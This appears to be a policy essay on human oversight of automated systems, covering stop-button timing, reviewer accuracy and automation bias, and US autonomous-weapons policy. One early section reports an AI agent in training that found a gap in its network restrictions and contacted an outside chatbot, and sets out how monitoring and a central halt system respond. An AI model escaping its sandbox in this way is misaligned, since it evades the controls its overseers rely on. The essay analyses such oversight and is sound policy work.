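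Ten seconds may not always be enough for a driver to understand the traffic around the car, and the regulation cannot guarantee that someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds has understood it. Its drafters assumed that drivers would sometimes fail to respond at all, and decided that the car should then stop. Stopping on a motorway carries its own danger, but the stop is planned and engineers can test it beforehand.

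### OpenAI's 35 seconds

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026 by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes its safety measures for models in training and in use. One of them is a central system that tracks the jobs its models run on research computers and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the delay arises because the computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

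This clock starts when somebody gives the order. It measures the fourth part of the response time, acting, and leaves out noticing, understanding and deciding. An incident at the company two months earlier shows how much longer those can take. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timings:

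| Event | Time since the agent's first successful query |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software raises an alert | about 12 minutes |
| An employee acknowledges it | about 15 minutes |
| Staff end the training run by hand | about 2 hours 42 minutes |

An agent that took 100 harmful actions a second would take 3,500 in 35 seconds, 72,000 in the 12 minutes before the alert, and 972,000 before the run ended. The real agent did nothing like this, but the proportions would be the same at any steady rate. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes, most of that time before staff noticed the problem.

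The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. An automatic limit is software that can fail, and one that is rarely needed can stay broken for a long time before anyone notices. Control Room partly addresses this, because model output also stops if Control Room goes down. When Knight's monitoring tool fell behind during heavy trading, orders kept going out.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Before issuing an order, officials would also have to notice the danger, understand it and decide to act. If they needed a day to agree, a halt time of 35 seconds would be a negligible part of the total delay.

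The trading and driving rules and OpenAI's own system all give software the first move, but they state times for different things.

| Rule or system | What happens without a person | What a person does | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Controls block orders over pre-set limits | Sets the limits, reviews and certifies the controls | Annual review |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Controls block orders and switch off repeating algorithms | Responds to alerts, switches algorithms back on | Alert within 5 seconds |
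| UN Regulation 157 | The car keeps driving, avoids collisions and stops if nobody responds | Takes over on request | At least 10 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre |
| OpenAI's research computers | Monitoring should stop a job if a model gets online | Can order a halt | 35 seconds from the order |

### From markets to decisions about people

Automatic limits suit markets because a firm can express them as numbers that software can check, such as a position of $2 million or a set number of repeated trades. The same approach can work for some harms to people. A benefits office could have its software pause if it refused twice as many claims as usual in one morning. Within hours, and without waiting for complaints, this would catch a crude fault such as an update that rejected every claim from one region.

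Counting works poorly when a fault barely changes the totals. At Knight, 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades, and a control that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have found the discrepancy. But a benefits office that receives 40,000 claims and issues 40,000 decisions has the same totals whether the decisions are right or wrong. Counting refusals would help little, because the earlier fault with foreign birth certificates would add only 40 to a normal 4,000 a day, a 1 per cent increase. A limit tight enough to detect that increase would also set off false alarms on many ordinary days.

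Noticing the problem is then the slow part of the response, and it can take weeks. If the office's sampling takes 25 working days to reveal that the error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, the software will have made 20,000 extra wrong decisions by then. It hardly matters whether the office can halt the software in 35 seconds or half an hour, so a law requiring a faster stop button would do almost nothing for these claimants.

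It is also hard to say how long the intervention window is. A trading firm can add up its losses in dollars and often buy back what it sold, at a price. When an office wrongly stops a benefit, the harm depends on the claimant. If the money arrives a month late, a claimant with savings may lose nothing, but one without savings may lose their home, and a back payment will not restore the tenancy. The window for correcting the same mistake can be a few days for one person and a year for another. A regulator would have to decide whether to protect the average claimant or the one with the least time, and the office usually does not know who has the least time.

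Stopping the system entirely would leave claimants without decisions, so the office could pause only refusals and cuts and keep granting claims, as long as it can afford some mistaken payments.

Decisions about people are easier to delay safely than trades. The value of a trade often depends on making it at once, so a rule that held every order for an hour would destroy the activity it was meant to make safe. A benefits office can almost always wait two weeks before a cut takes effect, at the cost of two more payments. The software can still decide in a fraction of a second, and the claimant and staff have two weeks to find any mistake.

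## Accuracy: whether reviewers notice errors as systems improve

A two-week delay before a benefit cut takes effect protects claimants only if someone spots the mistake in that time. Oversight rules tend to assume that a competent person with the file and enough time will spot it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check a machine's work on a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Participants corrected 82 per cent of the figures with mistaken digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent of the errors that could be recognised only by understanding the task's rules, although every screen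 displayed them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong.

More care might have caught the remaining wrong digits. It would have done less for participants who did not understand the rules.

### Automation bias, fading attention and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice containing deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice.

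*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, in which 72 physicians worked on six cases, three of them with seriously wrong advice. One group also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues. The ratings came from three other language models, so the trial mainly tested whether physicians use a good warning, and less whether they notice errors unaided.

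*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. The physician trials show that experts can be misled too, though those trials used invented cases with no patient at risk.

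Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that workload, tiredness and accountability also contribute to it, and that the deployer controls most of these. They add that warnings can make overseers too distrustful, so that they reject good outputs. The Act does not mention this opposite error.

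Attention also fades over time. Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in a 1983 paper on automation, which drew on studies of people watching for rare signals, that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those studies soon vanished, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A benefit claim also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the half-hour figure applies more directly to someone watching a live system than to someone reading files.

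People miss rare targets more often even when the image is still. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

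These misses have several causes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the rarity effect. These findings are encouraging because employers can do something about boredom and haste. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

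The exact percentages may not carry over from scanning images to reading claims, but the trend is still a concern for oversight law. If a system's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its reviewers move from the range where the players found nearly everything to the range where the players missed most of it.

### When overrides stop helping

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting outputs that were correct. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong output makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong. Review therefore removes *es* errors per case and creates (1 − *e*)*f* new ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only if

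es > (1 − e)f

which is the same as

e > f ÷ (s + f)

If a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct outputs, the break-even error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. The table shows the results for a million cases.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
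| 10% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 58,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 12,000 | 19,600 | 27,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 19,980 | 20,380 |

Review removes a net 42,000 errors when the software's error rate is 10 per cent but adds a net 13,800 when it is 1 per cent, although the reviewer is equally good in both cases. Better software leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. Review improves accuracy only when more than half of the outputs that the reviewer overturns were wrong.

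The benefits office's software is wrong in 2 per cent of 40,000 claims a day, and the office would need 4,000 officers to give each claim 42 minutes. If it hired them, at enormous expense, and they performed at these rates, they would correct 480 errors a day and create 784 new ones. The number of wrong decisions would rise from 800 a day to 1,104.

Few studies report both rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. A reviewer who overturned outputs at those rates would overturn as many correct outputs as wrong ones if 18.5 per cent of outputs were wrong. The researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the checks, so acting on the experts' objections would have improved the results. But noticing an error did not reliably lead the experts to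 act on it. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases after a planted error and in 17 per cent after a correct output.

### Unequal costs and changing reviewers

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If a missed error does harm *a* and a wrongly overturned output does harm *b*, the break-even rate becomes *fb* ÷ (*sa* + *fb*). For the same reviewer, the rate falls from 3.2 per cent to 0.33 per cent if a missed error is ten times as harmful, and rises to 25 per cent if a wrongly overturned output is ten times as harmful.

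The benefits office could use this to decide which decisions its officers should review. If an officer misses a wrongful refusal, the claimant may lose their home, whereas overturning a correct refusal costs the office some money. Reviewing refusals can therefore be worthwhile even when the software is very accurate. The case for reviewing grants is much weaker, because a missed error costs the office some money, while overturning a correct grant may leave the claimant without a home.

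The reviewer's time also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time spent, including time other people later lose to missed errors. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses other people 600, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. The model leaves out correct drafts that the worker spoils, and including them would raise the threshold.

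It also implies that *s* falls as the software improves, even for a worker who never gets bored. With those figures, the worker should check long enough to catch about 92 per cent of errors when one in ten drafts is wrong, 58 per cent when one in 50 is wrong, and 15 per cent when one in 100 is wrong. A drop in the catch rate could therefore mean that the worker is sensibly saving time or that they aren't paying attention. Lijo calculates that a worker who believes the software is ten times as accurate as it is will seem faster but increase the total time everyone spends.

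How much people's effort actually drops is less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI reportedly grew careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with poorer AI or none. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement.

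If *s* falls to 0.3 and *f* stays at 0.02, the break-even error rate nearly doubles, to 6.25 per cent. But *f* probably falls too, because people who search for rare targets become more likely to say that nothing is there, and a reviewer who rarely objects makes few wrong objections. With *s* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.002, the break-even rate is only 0.66 per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this reviewer would remove 3,000 errors in a million cases and add 1,980. The alarming last rows of the table therefore depend on the assumption that a reviewer keeps overturning one correct output in 50 however good the software gets. A real reviewer may drift towards approving everything, which would do little harm or good.

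An office that wants to apply the formula also has to know the error rate of its drafts. Lijo calculates that the office would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.85 per cent are wrong. For 0.1 per cent, it would have to audit about 3,000. In many decisions about people, nobody can say for certain which outcome was right, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to make automation bias hard to prove.

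### People and software compared

The largest comparison, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it covers an earlier generation of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

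Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which the AI correctly classified 73 per cent of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as oversight rules usually require. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks, and the AI involved is now well out of date. If the pattern holds, however, human review that improves results today may start to worsen them once the AI becomes better at the task than the reviewer.

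The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this with a newer system. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the AI was confident, they were less accurate than if they had simply followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. The researchers then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, even the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate combines the new model's assessments with the behaviour of the original participants, who were not professional fact-checkers.

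Professionals also make poor decisions when they override algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions in a US city, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) adds that judges rejected 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Among the people they released, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. This comparison measures only accuracy, and a judge may have had other legitimate reasons to release someone.

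### Errors that are rare and errors the reviewer cannot judge

A reviewer who misses a rare error may recognise it immediately when someone points it out. Shorter shifts, slower work and known errors mixed into the caseload can help such a reviewer, but they don't help one who would not recognise the error even after an hour with the file.

In an extreme example from Beck and colleagues' results, the AI's figure in one table was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants accepted the figure, so a lack of expertise can lead people to reject good outputs as well as accept bad ones. A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad at all will overturn both at the same rate. Then *s* equals *f*, and the break-even error rate is 50 per cent however often the reviewer objects, a higher rate than almost anyone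 would accept in software.

In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check in real time that it is doing so correctly. The person can only judge whether the decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". When a system is highly capable, the fact that a decision looks acceptable may be poor evidence that it is correct, because the remaining errors are likely to be plausible.

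Yet someone who is less accurate overall may still know something the software does not. The 10 per cent of bail judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information it lacked, such as a defendant's substance abuse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a glitch made the software show wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, which suggests they had other grounds for judging the case.

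A reviewer's contribution therefore depends on general skill and on having information the software lacks. At the licensing office, an officer who phones the applicant may learn something new, but one who rereads the same file will probably add little if the software is good. Connecting the software to more records will reduce this advantage, but some facts will still emerge only when somebody asks.

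### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Lawmakers also expect overseers to catch discrimination, which involves their own values as well as their skill. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

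The researchers had 528 people do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained software to predict the results of both tasks. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other data, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional then chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person chosen did well. Some professionals had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on its recommendations might lead them to discriminate.

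The professionals followed both versions about equally, and neither very much. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair version removed that preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic version led to discrimination against women instead, and also against Italians.

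Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The combination is awkward for oversight law because the professionals ignored much useful advice, yet their decisions still reflected some of the discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The choices were artificial and the payments small, but the participants came from the occupations that would oversee such systems, and the researchers had warned them.

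### Twelve assumptions the EDPS calls mistaken

The EDPS paper of September 2025 sets out twelve common assumptions about human oversight and gives an example against each.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
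| Automation does not influence human judgement | 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed software that scored the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK's 2020 exam grading algorithm |
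| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automatic flight controls |
| Operators have suitable means to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres could not easily assess or change its categories |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
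| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that assessed the risk of domestic violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
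| Operators have intentions that fit their role | Robodebt staff worked to targets for issuing debt notices |

Better software would make some of these assumptions safer, because operators need to step in less often when a system rarely fails outside its expected conditions. An operator's authority and training do not depend on the software's accuracy. But better software makes it riskier to assume that automation does not affect human judgement, that a person and a machine together perform better than the machine alone, or that the operator can do the task.

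Several of the examples, including the symptom checker and the cancer software, involve poor systems. They show that people can fail to stop even frequent or serious errors. The experiments on rare targets and on overrides are better evidence about very accurate systems.

### Review that does not improve accuracy

A society may want a person to review decisions even if this makes them slightly less accurate. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human involvement is a normative and political choice, and that it might persist even if software could do all the overseeing. A refused claimant may want an official who listens and has to answer for the refusal, and how much that matters can't be determined from accuracy figures.

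In the benefits office, full review by officers who catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of correct decisions adds 304 wrong decisions a day. Some of the people affected would have received the right answer from the software and may never learn that an officer changed it. Anyone who defends full review on grounds of dignity or accountability should be prepared to defend those wrong decisions too. A legislature that justifies review by its accuracy needs evidence that review makes decisions more accurate. The US scholar Ben Green would require agencies to produce evidence that it works.

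Review on request reduces the conflict, because the break-even rate applies only to the cases that people review. If 1 per cent of all decisions are wrong but 10 per cent of contested ones are, the same officers would add a net total of about 14 errors per thousand cases reviewed if they reviewed everything, but remove 42 per thousand if they reviewed only complaints. Sending officers the cases in which the software is least certain has a similar effect. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) makes a related case for human judgement in ambiguous credit decisions. Both arrangements miss errors that nobody contests and in which the software is confident.

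The office could also let officers hear every claimant but change a decision only when they learn a fact that the software did not have. New facts are what people are most likely to add, and this rule would prevent many of the bad overrides. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires that officers have the power to override the software, and the rule may restrict that power too much. The office would probably have to leave the power unrestricted and ask officers to record which new fact led them to use it.

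## Human judgment over the use of force: US weapons policy

The crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond, while a benefits office can wait two weeks before a cut takes effect. US policy on autonomous weapons has accounted for such short response times since 2012. The GDPR and the AI Act don't mention the speed or number of decisions, but the US policy treats both as reasons to require less approval in advance.

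Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), governs how the armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons with autonomous functions. Congress did not enact it, so the department can rewrite it without a vote.

### What the directive requires

The central rule comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, kept the wording. Neither text defines "appropriate". Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the rule concerns what people must be able to do, and it does not require anyone to approve each shot.

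The 2023 text classifies weapons by what the operator does once the weapon is active. A weapon's class largely determines whether senior officials must review it.

| Class | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
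| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then needs no further input | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attacks |

Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that if it cannot, it will stop or request operator input. This requirement handles speed fairly well, because people set the limits before the weapon starts. It does not cap the number of targets the weapon may attack within those limits.

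Here too, the number of human decisions does not show how many targets an operator has approved. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. The group has no maximum size, so one selection could cover four boats or four hundred drones.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include a rise in the number of weapons or the rate of attacks. Officials must confirm that someone will monitor for changes in use that could contribute to failures, and this monitoring might catch a very large increase. But the military could apparently expand from a hundred copies of a weapon to a hundred thousand under the original approval.

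The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 clause does not expressly preserve the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires one.

Neither version of the directive covers autonomous cyber capabilities. Software can attack many computers faster than almost any physical weapon can reach one target, so the directive leaves out cases in which an operator would have the least time to act. The law of war still applies to cyber operations, but the directive's senior review and its rule on human judgment do not.

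### Attacks too fast or too numerous to approve

Under the 2023 text, an operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and selects only equipment as targets. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with each in turn. These weapons still go through testing, legal review and ordinary approval, and the rule on human judgment still applies.

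Suppose a ship detects 20 missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. An operator who had to approve every shot would have at most two and a half seconds per missile, and less after allowing for the interceptors' flight time. The ship would probably be sunk if every shot needed approval, so the case for letting the system fire by itself is strong.

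The operator's remaining task is to stop the system when it makes a mistake. Suppose the system fires at a friendly aircraft and the interceptor takes eight seconds to hit. If the operator needs ten seconds to recognise the mistake and abort, the aircraft is lost, though the operator may stop the system before it hits another.

The 2023 glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Most oversight rules do not state that condition. Read strictly, the definition excludes a system that acts too fast for its operator to stop it in time, so such a system would lose the exemption. But the directive sets no time limit and lets the department decide what damage is unacceptable. The testing rules allow, but do not specifically require, measuring how quickly operators respond under realistic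 conditions.

In 2012 the exemption covered only crewed platforms and installations, and it barred weapons from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version restricts targets to equipment, but it also covers "networked" defence, in which the weapon need not be at the base it protects. A new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack.

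That addition is harder to justify, because a slow response on a crewed ship can kill the crew, whereas a slow response around a drone may destroy only the drone. The addition will also matter more as the number of drones grows. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to start operating by October 2027. Part of its mission is to build such weapons rapidly and at scale. The directive sets no maximum number of armed drones per operator, so 100 operators could go from supervising one drone each to supervising 100 each if the number of drones grew from 100 to 10,000.

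### When software proposes the targets

The main US decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. The 2023 directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", a phrase missing from the 2012 list of exclusions.

A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of a weapon. The weapon would then probably be semi-autonomous, since that class includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review either. On both readings, a person's approval keeps the system out of the review.

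This was reasonable while finding targets took a lot of human work. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the change to a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. Stanley recalled that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had sifted through drone footage by hand, and that "scaling operations meant scaling people". The number of analysts therefore limited the number of targets, even though no rule did, much as the officers' working hours once limited the number of licences.

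Suppose ten officers approve strikes and each has six productive hours a day. If software proposes 100 targets a day, they have 36 minutes for each. At 1,000 targets they have 3.6 minutes, and at 10,000 they have about 22 seconds. All three cases have the same status under the directive, because an operator still selects every target.

Approving a target also involves several judgments. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes between choosing the target, deciding on the amount of force and assessing the likely civilian harm. A reviewer might confirm in a minute that a photograph shows a warehouse, but would need longer to find out whether people live next door.

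In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) argues that AI companies' "red lines" on fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the targeting tools they are already helping to build. The directive has a similar gap, because it reserves its strictest procedure for weapons that act without a person's approval.

### The Iran campaign

US forces used Maven heavily in their 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in those 24 hours.

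| Figure | Whose strikes | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | US | 86 seconds |
| 2,000 targets within 96 hours | US | 173 seconds |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | US and Israel | 203 seconds |

The first row works out to an average of one target every 86 seconds, which does not show how long anyone reviewed each target. If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had 2.4 hours per target. Analysts may also have studied a fixed site months before the war, or an officer may have spent ten seconds on each target. An investigator would need to know how many qualified people reviewed targets, how long each had the file open and what they checked.

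Stanley's statement has the same limitation. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but later says the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These figures may describe different stages of the process, and neither separates out the time spent on human review. Maven has more than 50,000 users, but it is unclear from that total how many of them check targets.

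Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school as a military facility. Just Security notes that the strike has not been publicly attributed to an AI error, and that later reporting indicates commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. When Just Security published its analysis in mid-2026, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

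The remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers saw only the old label, they needed a recent image or another source, and more time with the same file would not have helped. If commanders ignored a warning, someone had already found the problem, and the failure was in the commanders' response. Haste could have contributed in either case, but the available accounts do not establish that it did.

On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The warning is consistent with a fixed staff having less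 time for each target as the list grows, but it does not show how long US officers spent on targets in Iran.

### The disputed 20 seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on Israel's use of AI in targeting in Gaza, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recalls. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

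The Israeli military disputed the report, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Twenty seconds may be enough to check that a target is male, but it is far too short to examine the evidence that he is a fighter. If the account is accurate, the approval added almost nothing to the software's judgment. But the account rests on anonymous testimony, and one officer's habits may not represent everyone's. Israel's reply describes what its analysts must do but not how long they take, so both accounts could be partly true. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. Logs showing when analysts opened and approved each file would be much better evidence than the testimony or the written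 procedure.

### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, to account for the rapid development of AI. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. As of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a revised directive, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the latest public text.

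The memorandum describes the revision only in general terms. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Like Article 14's stop button, this definition assumes that corrective action can come in time. Commanders remain accountable, and their accountability must keep pace with AI capabilities, but the memorandum does not explain how a commander would keep up with ten times as many targets.

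*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions and points out that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could redraw the classes of weapons, and moving a weapon from one class to another can remove the need for senior review.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Gallego told NOTUS that he did not want the department to rush into a policy without thinking through the consequences. He also feared that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS published its report.

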